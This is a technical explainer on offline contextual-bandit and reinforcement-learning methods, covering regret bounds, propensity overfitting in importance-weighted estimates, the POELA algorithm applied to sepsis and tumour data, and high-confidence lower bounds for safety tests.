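Doubly robust learning combines the two approaches by adding an importance-weighted correction to the predicted rewards, based on the prediction error for each logged action. If a large network fits every logged reward exactly, these errors are zero and the method reduces to reward prediction. Fitting the reward model on separate data restores the correction, but the objective can then become unstable again if rewards are noisy.

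### A lower bound on regret

For two actions and a policy class that can fit every record, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the expected regret of the policy-based learner at the logged contexts is at least

τ × average over visitors of p(x) × Δ(x)

Here τ is a lower limit on the probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action, Δ(x) is the difference between the two actions' expected rewards for visitor x, and p(x) is the probability that the objective is unstable at x. In the example with A and B, the bound is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, which equals what the copying policy loses.

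An unstable objective makes the learned choice depend on which action the log contains. With two actions, one of the two possible records leads to the worse choice, and each record occurs with probability at least τ. The bound does not depend on the number of records, because each new record brings a new visitor and another random choice.

Small policy classes behave differently. With M policies, n records and rewards that span a range of 1, the bandit error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

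(2/τ) × √( log(2M/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,000 policies, 10,000 records, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound on regret is 0.09. A class that can fit any pattern of choices between two actions contains at least 2ⁿ different policies on n records. The bound is then about 2.4 for any large n, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

The lower bound also explains why more random logging can make the learned policy worse. If the behaviour policy shows the better offer, B, to 90% of visitors, copying it loses 0.1 per visitor. Copying a fair coin loses 0.5, even though logging with the coin gives more evidence about A and caps the weights at 2 rather than 10. This depends on the behaviour policy being good. If it showed A to 90% of visitors, copying it would lose 0.9, and a fair coin would be an improvement.

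Reward prediction benefits from random logging. The regret of reward prediction is at most 2/√τ times the root mean squared error of its predictions on data like that in the log. With a prediction error of 0.1, the regret is at most 0.63 when τ is 0.1 and 0.28 when τ is 0.5. A guarantee that large networks predict rewards well therefore also gives a limit on regret.

The lower bound covers only visitors in the log, and a network might still do well on new ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that a simple method, which treats each new visitor like the most similar one in the log, does not. In an example like the one with A and B, its regret stays at half the difference between the rewards however many records there are. If every reward is visible, the same method's regret approaches zero as the log grows. They conjecture that a similar lower bound holds for neural networks but could not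 prove it.

They also show that the policy-based problem can be identical to learning from data with some wrong labels. Suppose the right action has a reward of 0.8 and the behaviour policy picks it 80% of the time, while the wrong action has a reward of 0.2 and is picked 20% of the time. Reward divided by probability is 1 for both actions, so the estimate counts how many logged actions the new policy reproduces. Maximising it is the same as training a classifier on data with 20% of the labels wrong.

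### Experiments with resampled actions and images

The first experiment used 100 synthetic records with ten features and two actions. Each action's reward was a random linear function of the features plus noise, and the behaviour policy chose between the actions uniformly at random. The networks had one hidden layer of 512 units. Both actions' rewards had the same sign in about three quarters of the records, which makes the policy-based objective unstable on those records.

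Brandfonbrener and colleagues kept the visitors and rewards fixed, resampled the logged actions with 20 random seeds, and trained a policy-based network and a reward-predicting network on each version. The policy-based networks often disagreed with one another on 500 new visitors, while the reward-predicting networks chose nearly the same actions. In a second test with 50 independent datasets, the policy-based method had a large bandit error and the reward-predicting method had almost none.

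The other experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The action is to guess the category, and the reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. They trained an 18-layer network on 45,000 images, once with uniformly random guesses and once with the better guesses that Joachims and colleagues had used. They ran the policy-based learner with two baselines:

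| Baseline | Score for a right guess | Score for a wrong guess | Effect of a logged wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | The network learns to repeat it |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | The network learns to avoid it |

With uniform guesses, about 40,500 of the logged guesses are wrong. At a baseline of −0.1, a network that fits every record repeats all of these wrong guesses. A smaller model could still learn the right categories, because within a category such as cats, the label "cat" has eleven times the weight of any single wrong label.

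The learner with the −0.1 baseline had the largest bandit error on both logs, and reward prediction had the smallest on the uniform log. On the log with better guesses, the learner with the 0.1 baseline did about as well as reward prediction. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between the two baselines is strong evidence for the explanation because the learners differed only in that constant. The learning curves for the −0.1 baseline showed clear overfitting, and stopping early could have helped somewhat by keeping the network from fitting every record.

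Most earlier experiments also used logged choices made from classification data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that this hid the problem, because any constant between 0 and 1 makes the objective stable when exactly one action is correct. No such constant exists when every offer earns something.

### When reward prediction does worse

The analysis assumes one-step decisions, known logging probabilities and a behaviour policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect similar problems with longer trajectories but did not test this. They also warn that policy-based learning may do better when actions are continuous, when hidden factors influenced both choices and rewards, or when the model is too small to represent the true rewards.

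The advertising company Criteo has since found evidence for the last exception. Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* that the chance of a click can vary a hundredfold with the website and the user, but typically less than twofold between a good and an average recommendation. A small reward model can therefore predict clicks fairly well and still rank the recommendations badly.

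One simulation had 128 types of visitor and 32 actions, and its models lacked some of the features that determined the rewards. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, reward prediction scored 0.76 with 10,000 records and levelled off at 0.84 with 500,000. A policy-based learner with smoothed importance weights rose from 0.82 to 0.96 over the same range. In the largest log, each type of visitor appeared about 3,900 times on average, so the policy could not copy individual records.

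A policy-based model at Criteo beat the existing reward model according to importance sampling on held-out logs, but the advantage did not carry over to the live system. Gilotte and colleagues suspect that each banner slightly affects what a user does later, which a one-step method ignores, but they cannot explain why the policy-based method suffered more than others.

### Later tests with language models

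Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, tested reward prediction on language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models chose one of ten categories for each message to a bank, or one of six emotions for each short text. The log recorded only whether each choice was right. The table gives accuracy after training on 5,000 records, and its third column shows a common method that trains only on the correct choices.

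| Task and model size | Before training | Right choices only | Reward prediction | All labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages, 0.6 billion | 0.851 | 0.905 | 0.931 | 0.946 |
| Bank messages, 1.7 billion | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.947 | 0.953 |
| Emotions, 0.6 billion | 0.540 | 0.615 | 0.827 | 0.871 |

The bandit error, estimated as the difference between the last two columns, is 1.5 and 0.6 percentage points on the bank messages and about 4 on emotions, where the behaviour policy was wrong more often. Importance weights did not improve reward prediction. These results support the 2021 finding that large models can learn well by predicting rewards, but Yuan did not run a policy-based learner like the one that failed on CIFAR-10. Each question also had exactly one right answer, and in that case a constant baseline would have made such a learner stable.

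Action-stability protects a learner from the randomness of the logged choices but not from noise in the outcomes, so reward prediction can still memorise noisy rewards. When Yuan reversed 30% of the recorded outcomes and trained to the end, accuracy on the bank messages fell to 0.734, below the untrained model's 0.851. Stopping training when the model best predicted held-out outcomes limited the drop in accuracy from the noise to about 4 points.

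Training only on right choices is a simple case of the reward-weighted objective that Aouali and Sakhi recommend for very large action sets. With positive weights, that objective is highest when the policy always repeats the logged action, so a network that fits every record would copy the log here too.

Copying is less harmful when the behaviour policy is already good, as it often is when developers train a language model on answers from its own earlier version. The baseline is then usually the average reward of several answers to the same question. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering this baseline, as a method from Meta does, amounts to adding a term that encourages the new model to imitate the earlier version. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets this as useful pessimism, because it keeps the new model close to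 answers in the data.

A higher baseline gives more answers a negative score. Training then lowers their log-probability, which has no lower limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that a standard method without protection against this lost much of its accuracy on school mathematics problems as the policy that produced the training answers became less like the current one.

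## Treatment policies that score well by avoiding the sickest patients

Patients who are very ill when they arrive at a hospital tend to do worse than others under any treatment. A treatment policy cannot change how ill they are on arrival, but its choices affect how much they count in an importance-weighted estimate. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, by Yao Liu, Yannis Flet-Berliac and Emma Brunskill, shows that a search can raise a policy's estimated value by choosing treatments that the patients who did badly did not receive in the logs. Those patients then have zero weight and are left out of the average. This is a form of propensity overfitting, the manipulation of weights already seen in one-step logs, but here it can remove a whole group of patients from the evaluation.

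### How patients drop out of the average

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients, 50 severely ill and 50 mildly ill. Each patient received one treatment. Twenty of the severely ill patients survived, as did 45 of the mildly ill, and the choice of treatment made no difference. If the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, every policy has a value of 0.65.

A policy could instead treat mildly ill patients as the doctors do but give every severely ill patient a treatment that none of the 50 received. Each mildly ill patient then has a weight of 1 and each severely ill patient a weight of 0, so the self-normalised estimate is 45/50 = 0.90, the survival rate of the mildly ill alone.

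Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill split the self-normalised estimate into three parts to locate this error. For a starting state x, such as "severely ill", let p(x) be the share of logged patients who started there and W(x) their share of the total weight. Let v(x) be the policy's true value for such patients and r(x) the weighted average of their logged returns. Then

estimate = Σ p(x) v(x) + Σ (W(x) − p(x)) v(x) + Σ W(x) (r(x) − v(x))

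The first sum is the policy's true value for the mix of patients in the records. The second is the error from giving some groups more weight than their share of patients, and the third is the error in estimating returns within each group. (The published formula reverses the sign of the second sum, so its terms do not add up to the estimate.) In the hospital example, the first sum is 0.65 and the third is 0. The second is 0.5 × 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25, which is the whole overestimate.

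The second part should be close to zero, because a policy has no influence on which patients arrive. For each starting state, the average weight should be close to 1, but a search that maximises the estimate is not constrained to keep it there.

The paper's own example is more extreme. In half of the starting states, one action gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. In the other half, half of the actions give −1 and the rest give −5. The best possible policy gets 1 and −1 equally often, so its value is 0. The behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random. There are fewer records than actions, and only one record shows a reward of 1.

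A policy can repeat the logged action in the one record with a reward of 1 and choose an unlogged action in every other logged state. Only that record then has any weight, so the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1. The ordinary estimate is the number of actions divided by the number of records, which is 2 for 100 actions and 50 records. If the policy picks its unlogged actions at random, its true value is about −1.5, because the average reward is almost 0 in the good states and −3 in the bad ones.

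### Whether held-out patients reveal it

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill argue that splitting the data is generally not enough to expose this problem. A policy that scores well by avoiding the treatments very ill patients usually receive may score well on the held-out patients for the same reason, depending on how often doctors choose the treatments it recommends.

If the doctors in the hospital example chose between two treatments by flipping a coin, a policy could avoid the 50 severely ill patients only by memorising the coin flips. Among 50 new severely ill patients, about 25 would receive the treatment the policy would choose, each with a weight of 2. The group would regain its share of the weight, and the estimate would return to about 0.65.

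But suppose the policy chooses a treatment that doctors give to only 1% of severely ill patients. There is a 61% chance that none of 50 new severely ill patients received it, and then the held-out estimate is again about 0.90. If one did, that patient has a weight of 100, twice the total weight of the mildly ill patients. The estimate is then about 0.97 if the patient survived and 0.30 if not. With 500 severely ill patients in the held-out data, the chance that none received the treatment falls below 1%.

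Long trajectories make matches rare even when every single choice is common. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill describe a treatment problem that works roughly as follows. Doctors choose between a drug and an operation with equal probability. The drug leads to a return of 1 or −1, equally often. Half of the operations succeed at once, with a return of 1. The others lead to a series of further decisions, each between two options, and always end with a return of −5. The drug is worth 0 and the operation −2. (The paper gives −1.5 for the operation, but the average of 1 and −5 is −2.)

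If there are ten further decisions, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and a search can choose one that no logged patient received. About 25 of 100 held-out patients go through the ten decisions, and there is a 98% chance that none of them received the chosen sequence either. The table shows the typical held-out estimates in that case, with the original returns and with 5 added to every return so that none is negative.

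| | Drug | Operation, then the unlogged sequence |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | −2 |
| Ordinary estimate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 0 | 1 |
| True value, with 5 added | 5 | 3 |
| Ordinary estimate, with 5 added | 5 | 3 |
| Self-normalised estimate, with 5 added | 5 | 6 |

Both estimators score the operation higher when returns can be negative. Once the returns are shifted to be non-negative, the ordinary estimate ranks the two policies correctly, but the self-normalised estimate still gives the operation the best possible score. The paper's warning about held-out data therefore holds for self-normalised estimates when matches are rare, but not for the ordinary estimate with non-negative returns.

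### The choice of estimator in a safety test

The ordinary estimate equals the self-normalised estimate multiplied by the average weight. When patients drop out and nothing replaces their weight, the average weight falls below 1. As in one-step logs, this lowers the ordinary estimate if returns cannot be negative. In the hospital example, the ordinary estimate is 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, below the true 0.65. Setting the worst possible return to 0 counts the lost weight as if it belonged to patients with the worst outcome.

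A safety test should therefore use the ordinary estimate, with returns shifted so that the lowest is 0. The 2015 algorithm's test already does this. The algorithm's search relies partly on a self-normalised estimate and may favour a policy that avoids the sickest patients, but such a policy would be unlikely to reach the level the test requires.

A high ordinary estimate can still be wrong. If one severely ill patient in the held-out data received the 1% treatment and survived, the ordinary estimate in the hospital example would be 1.45. But that patient's weight would also put the 95% t bound at about −0.2, so the policy would fail the test, as would many good policies with equally uneven weights.

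*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) keeps the self-normalised estimate but accounts for lost patients. The method keeps the logged patients and repeatedly redraws their treatments from the behaviour policy, which shows how small the total weight could have been. It then subtracts a margin for chance from the estimate and multiplies the result by a factor between 0 and 1, computed from these simulations. In the hospital example with the 1% treatment, the factor is about 0.53, which would cut the estimate from 0.90 to 0.47 even without the margin.

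The proof covers only one-step decisions with a known behaviour policy and exactly one rewarded action per state. The guarantee does not apply to the hospital example, which violates the last condition, and hospital records usually violate all three.

### Sepsis policies that withhold treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) studied policies learned from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

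The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no equally ill patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated a rarely tried option as potentially better than one with known bad results.

Held-out data did not expose such policies reliably. In each of 50 random splits, Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy on 80% of the patients and evaluated several policies on the rest. Never giving fluids or vasopressors scored highest under one self-normalised estimator. That estimate gave weight only to patients whose doctors had given neither treatment, and these patients were less ill to begin with. The ordinary estimators were not a practical alternative, because their values lay many orders of magnitude outside the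 possible range of −100 to 100.

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) found the same preference for a policy without drugs, using four models of how doctors choose treatments. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) did not use such estimates for sepsis, partly because withholding treatment from critical patients would remove most of the deaths from the average.

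Gottesman and colleagues recommend always inspecting the weights. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, only 25 on average had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician is a system that recommends sepsis treatments. Its developers concede in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that "little inference can be drawn" where its policy differs from the doctors'.

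Gottesman and colleagues counted patients with nonzero weights. Recent studies report equally small numbers using the standard formula for effective sample size, which gives a value that also falls when a few weights dominate. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a learned policy for treating stroke had an effective sample size of 94 out of 44,894 patients. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a policy that picked treatments at random had an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500.

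A large effective sample size is only weak reassurance about an estimate, though a tiny one is a good reason to distrust it. Suppose 81% of all patients survive but only 40% of the sickest tenth do. If a policy copies the doctors for everyone else but chooses different treatments for the sickest tenth, those patients get zero weight and the effective sample size is still 90% of the patients. The self-normalised estimate of survival rises to about 86%, but only because the sickest patients are left out. Checking whether the average weight among the sickest patients is close to 1 would reveal this, provided there are enough of them.

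### Restricting the search to eligible actions

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill's remedy is an algorithm called POELA, short for Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions. It lets a policy choose only treatments that a similar patient received. If d is a chosen radius, the eligible actions in state x at step h are

A(x) = { a : the data contain a state x′ at step h with action a and dist(x, x′) ≤ d }

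A neural network assigns a probability to every action. The algorithm sets the probabilities of ineligible actions to zero and rescales the others so they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network to increase the self-normalised estimate minus a variance penalty, with each trajectory's weight capped at 1,000. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing.

In the hospital example, the policy could no longer give severely ill patients a treatment that none of them had received. It would have to choose among treatments logged for similar patients, so some of those patients would still count toward the policy's estimated value.

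The paper proves a version of this for policies whose action probabilities change gradually from one state to the next. If no probability changes by more than L per unit of distance, and there are K actions, then the one-step weights of all logged states within distance d of any logged state add up to at least

1 − d × L × K

This guarantee is weak. With 25 treatments, it is above zero only if no treatment's probability changes by more than 0.04 within the radius, and the algorithm doesn't enforce that limit. The total weight should also be about equal to the number of patients in the neighbourhood, so if there are 50, a total of 1 is only a fiftieth of what it should be.

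The guarantee also applies only to single steps, but a trajectory's weight is a product over all steps. In the example with the operation, POELA works if the state records all earlier choices and the radius is small enough to keep different histories apart, because the policy must then follow a sequence that some patient received. If one patient matches, the capped weight of 1,000 on a return of −5 lowers the estimate to about −4.7, and the search avoids the operation. But if the state does not record earlier choices, both options soon become eligible at every step, and the search can again put together a sequence that nobody received.

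POELA's restriction relaxes as data accumulate. With a fixed radius, every action that doctors sometimes take in a state eventually becomes eligible in that state. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill prove that, for a finite set of policies and a weight cap that grows more slowly than the data, the value of the chosen policy approaches that of the best policy in the set. A fixed mixing weight, by contrast, would keep the policy close to the old one even with unlimited data.

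The result depends on what counts as a similar patient. POELA uses Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences in all features, so a decisive difference in one blood test can be outweighed by differences in dozens of irrelevant readings. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill suggest learning a better distance when there are many features. They decided against using a fixed number of nearest neighbours because, where data are sparse, even the nearest patients can be very different.

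Gottesman and colleagues showed how much such choices can change the learned policy. They grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the procedure with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment decisions. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

### The tumour simulator

Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill first tested POELA on a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours, where they could measure the true value of each policy. Each month for 30 months, a policy gives either a full dose of chemotherapy or none. The return rewards a smaller tumour and penalises a high drug concentration. The behaviour policy followed a fixed nine-month schedule 70% of the time and chose at random otherwise.

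The policy's inputs are the tumour's diameter, the drug concentration and the month. This state is not Markovian, meaning it leaves out information that would help predict what happens next. The second version of the simulator has a Markovian state and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

POELA was compared with four other methods. Two of them, like POELA, maximised a self-normalised estimate. One allowed only actions whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeded a threshold, and the other added the variance penalty from Norm-POEM. The remaining two, BCQ and PQL, were value-based methods, which predict reward, and both avoid actions with little support in the data.

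Each method had 1,000 training episodes and 1,000 validation episodes, and the experiment ran five times. The table gives averages with standard errors, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy found by direct experimentation in the simulator. The error is the self-normalised validation estimate minus the true value.

| Method | True value, original version | Error, original version | True value, Markovian version | Error, Markovian version |
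|---|---|---|---|---|
| POELA | 95.9 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.9 | 89.5 ± 1.3 | 5.1 ± 2.0 |
| Probability threshold | 77.0 ± 13.8 | 16.1 ± 13.6 | 69.2 ± 10.2 | 24.9 ± 9.7 |
| Variance penalty | 77.3 ± 14.6 | 15.7 ± 14.3 | 63.3 ± 13.3 | 30.8 ± 12.6 |
| BCQ | 13.6 ± 0.2 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 82.7 ± 15.2 | 14.8 ± 14.9 |
| PQL | 19.6 ± 5.7 | 74.5 ± 6.2 | 100.0 ± 0.4 | −2.7 ± 1.8 |

In the original version, POELA's validation estimates were nearly right on average, while those of the two closest competing methods were about 16 points too high. But those two methods' standard errors are so large that the 16-point overestimate is only a little more than one standard error, and so is POELA's advantage in true value. Four runs with a value of about 91 and one with about 20 would produce similar figures, so each method may have had only one very bad run.

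The evidence is stronger where the algorithms had to estimate the behaviour policy from the data with a neural network. In that setting, POELA scored 92.3, the threshold method 59.6 (standard error 13) and the variance penalty 46.7 (standard error 14). The validation estimates for the threshold method and the variance penalty were too high by 31 and 43 points, respectively.

Some of these errors may come from ordinary selection, because each method's settings were chosen using the same validation data. The simulator is also a poor test of the probability threshold. The behaviour policy gives every action a probability of either 0.15 or 0.85, so a threshold below 0.15 excludes nothing and a higher one leaves only the nine-month schedule, which has a value of 68.1.

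PQL clearly did best in the Markovian version, for which it was designed. In the original version, the value-based methods did very poorly partly because of when training stopped. Keeping the checkpoint of each policy with the best validation estimate raised PQL from 19.6 to 74.8 and BCQ from 13.6 to 57.8. With an estimated behaviour policy as well, BCQ reached 92.9, almost the same as POELA's 94.2.

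Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill also checked whether the competing methods avoided trajectories with bad outcomes. More than 95% of the original version's trajectories had low returns. In the training data, these trajectories received 5.4% of the total weight under POELA's policy and 0.5% under the variance-penalty method. The difference supports the researchers' explanation, although a good policy should also give little weight to bad outcomes that treatment could have prevented.

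### The sepsis records

The second test used records of 14,971 patients with sepsis. Each patient had 44 measurements and up to 20 four-hour steps, and the treatments were 25 dose combinations like those in Gottesman and colleagues' study. The return was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise. The researchers used 60% of the patients for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. Because the records do not contain the doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment, the researchers estimated them from the 100 most similar patient states. They considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation data.

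| Method | Test estimate | Bootstrap bounds | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| POELA | 92.3 | 90.9 to 95.8 | 437 |
| Probability threshold | 90.2 | 87.2 to 93.3 | 298 |
| Variance penalty | 86.9 | 83.5 to 89.7 | 289 |
| BCQ | 25.6 | 7.9 to 41.9 | 207 |
| PQL | 27.0 | 13.4 to 42.5 | 218 |
| Doctors | 81.1 | 79.8 to 82.2 | 2,995 |

POELA had the best estimate and the largest effective sample size of the learned policies, but the doctors' policy is the only one here whose true value is known. Taken literally, POELA's estimate would mean that deaths within 90 days fell from 19% to under 8%. The estimates are self-normalised, so they can be too high if very ill patients also have zero importance weight in the test data. The bounds do not cover this risk, because resampling patients does not change a weight of zero.

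In the training data, the three policy-search methods put between 0.1% and 2.8% of the total weight on patients who died, with POELA at the top of that range. Under the doctors' policy, the share would be about 19%, judging by the test data. (The paper puts low-return patients at over 60% of the data, which does not fit the doctors' average of 81.1.) POELA is therefore less prone than the other two methods to avoid patients who died, but we cannot tell from the weights how many of those deaths better treatment would have prevented.

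For patients with severe organ failure, POELA mostly chose treatments similar to the doctors', with more emphasis on high doses of vasopressors. The other methods departed further from what the doctors did. POELA's similarity to the doctors makes its policy more plausible to a clinician, but it does not measure the policy's value.

As expected, the training estimate rose from 91.6 to 99.1 as the radius grew from 0.4 to 1.0, while the test estimate rose from 86.6 to 91.5 at a radius of 0.8 and then fell to 90.2. Over the same range, the effective sample size in the test data fell from 1,278 to 543. The results also depended on how the doctors' behaviour was modelled. When a neural network was used for this instead of the 100 most similar states, POELA's estimate was 86.4 and its lower bound was 79.7, below the doctors' average.

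The minimum effective sample size made a large difference for the rival methods. Without it, PQL had the highest test estimate, 96.3, but its effective sample size was 1.27. The effective sample size of the two rival policy-search methods fell to 21, while POELA's was still 528.

Outside medicine, POELA's advantage was less consistent. In simulated robot-walking tasks with 200 episodes of data each, a version of POELA for continuous actions performed about as well as other methods on some datasets but clearly worse than a value-based method on two others.

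### Which clinical comparisons the data can support

Some researchers avoid importance weights by building a simulator from patient records, in which they can calculate every policy's value exactly. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used example, has 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Its outcomes are estimated from the records only for treatments that doctors used more than 20 times in a given state. This covers 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, and the outcomes for the rest have to be assumed.

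*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares two ways to model treatments that doctors rarely use for patients in a given state. The default gives a rare treatment the average effect of the common ones in that state. The alternative assumes that the patient dies. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.78 under the default, the same as the doctors, but only 0.01 under the alternative. The doctors' rate also falls under the alternative, to 0.42, because in nearly half of all stays they use at least one treatment that is rare for the patient's state.

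Assuming that rare treatments lead to death gives a lower bound on a policy's value, whatever those treatments really do. The ordinary importance-sampling estimate is similar when the lowest return is 0, because it also counts missing evidence as the worst outcome. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if rare treatments are no better than the common treatments whose average stands in for them. Alif and colleagues accept that one policy beats another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

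They applied this rule to policies from 20 learning methods. Among comparisons involving at least one policy that used rare treatments, only 6.6% could be settled without the assumption about hidden benefits. With the assumption, the share rose to 46.3%, but it dropped to 24.9% if rare treatments had even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit. Without the assumption, none of the policies in a separate set of 19 could be shown to beat the doctors, or even random treatment.

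To test the rule, Alif and colleagues built similar benchmarks from a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. None of 152,237 accepted comparisons was wrong when they used the exact effects of common treatments, but 10.6% of accepted comparisons were wrong when they estimated those effects from simulated records, as anyone building a real benchmark must. Most of the mistakes came from noise in the estimates for common treatments, which no rule for rare treatments can remove.

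Missing patient information caused further errors. When the state omitted whether patients had diabetes, 43.7% of the accepted comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when it was included. On the sepsis simulator, with 2,000 to 10,000 hospital stays, statistically valid bounds on the treatment effects spanned 94% of the range of possible values, which was too wide to settle any comparison.

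## Getting a sharper bound from few held-out trajectories

Bounds as wide as those on the sepsis simulator lead the company to reject good policies along with bad ones. A better search cannot fix this. If the candidate is good but the bound is too loose to show it, the company needs more trajectories or a sharper bound, and most ways of sharpening a bound add an assumption.

A loose bound can greatly increase the number of trajectories needed to confirm an improvement. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues used Adobe's advertising simulator to evaluate a new policy that earned 0.086 clicks per user, 12% more than the behaviour policy's 0.0765. With their strict bound, they needed about two million trajectories to confirm an improvement, and even then the bound was only 0.077. If the company could have tried the new policy directly and clicks were independent, a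 t bound would typically have needed about 2,600 users.

### The three bounds of 2015

The strict bound caps the weighted returns. Since they cannot be negative, replacing every value above a threshold c with c can only lower their average. A lower bound on the capped average is therefore also a lower bound on the policy's value. At 95% confidence it is

X̄ − 8.6 × c/(n − 1) − 2.7 × s/√n

where X̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the capped values. A high cap makes the middle term large, while a low cap discards much of the policy's real value. On the 100,000 mountain-car trajectories, the best cap was about 100 and gave the bound of 0.154 mentioned earlier. Without a cap, the same formula gave −129,703. An older inequality that depends on the largest value in the sample, not the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

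The cap must not depend on the trajectories used to compute the bound, so the algorithm sets aside one twentieth of the safety data to choose it. With 80 safety trajectories, it uses four to choose the cap and the other 76 to compute the bound.

The other two bounds each require an extra assumption. Student's t assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. The bootstrap assumes that the sample represents the full distribution well enough for resampled averages to show how much the sample average could vary.

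The last column of the table shows how many safety trajectories each bound needs for its average value to reach 0.5 in an easy case. In this case, every weight is 1, and 60% of users have a return of 1 while the rest have 0.

| Bound | Extra assumption | Error rate in the gamma simulation (5% allowed) | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | None | 0 in all trials | 340 |
| Student's t | The average is roughly normal | Below 5% at first, close to 5% at 2,000 values | 70 |
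| Bootstrap | The sample represents the distribution | About 5% throughout | About 70 |

The error rates come from the gamma simulation described earlier. Thomas and colleagues ran it 100,000 times for each bound, with samples of 20 to 2,000 values. The bootstrap did best because it adjusts for skew, and skew makes the t bound too cautious in small samples.

However, real weighted returns can have a much heavier tail than this gamma distribution. The largest of 100,000 draws from it would typically be about seven times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was about 1,650 times the mean. The simulation therefore does not show that the bootstrap's error rate would stay near 5% in a real safety test.

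Both approximate bounds can also fail when bad outcomes are rare. Suppose a hospital requires 98% survival, and a new policy close to the old one has a true survival rate of 97%. If all weights are about 1, there is a 9% chance that all 80 patients in the safety data survive. The standard deviation is then zero and every bootstrap resample has an average of 1, so both bounds are 1 and the policy passes. With only 80 patients, the capped bound cannot exceed 0.89, so it would reject any policy, even one that saved everyone.

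Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate bounds on two grounds. The first is that medical researchers already rely on the bootstrap for high-risk decisions. The second is that even the strict bound assumes future users will behave like past ones, and where behaviour changes over time, that assumption may cause more error than assuming normality. This second argument is fair for websites, but the two errors can add up.

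### Adding a model to importance sampling

Making the estimates less noisy can also raise the lower bound. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) extends doubly robust estimation from one-step decisions to trajectories. As in the one-step version, the estimator uses importance weights only to correct the errors in a model's predictions.

The model supplies Q̂(s, a), the predicted total reward from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. V̂(s) is the average of these predictions over the new policy's actions. Working backwards from the last step, the estimate at step t is

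Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

where ρₜ is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the behaviour policy's, rₜ is the reward, and D is zero after the last step. (With discounting, Dₜ₊₁ is multiplied by γ.) If Q̂ is zero everywhere, this is the per-decision version of importance sampling.

On the earlier site, users accept offer A 60% of the time and offer B 40%, and the behaviour policy shows each half the time. The new policy always shows A, and a crude model predicts 0.5 for every visit. With one visit per user, a user who saw B counts as 0.5. A user who saw A counts as 0.5 + 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 after accepting and −0.5 after declining. The average is 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is the correct value even though the model was wrong.

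The next table gives the number of safety trajectories needed for the average bound to reach 0.5, using the same normal approximation as the earlier table on mixing weights.

| Estimator | One visit per user | Ten visits per user |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | 230 | 106,000 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 230 | 7,200 |
| Doubly robust, 0.5 predicted for every visit | 130 | 1,500 |
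| Doubly robust, exact predictions | 130 | 1,300 |

Even the crude model removes most of the avoidable noise. Jiang and Li saw something similar in mountain car, where a constant guess for each step usually beat both ordinary and self-normalised importance sampling. But even an exact model leaves the noise in rewards and state transitions, which the weights multiply. They proved that no unbiased estimator can do better if every distinct history counts as a separate state. Any further gain requires an assumption about how histories resemble one another.

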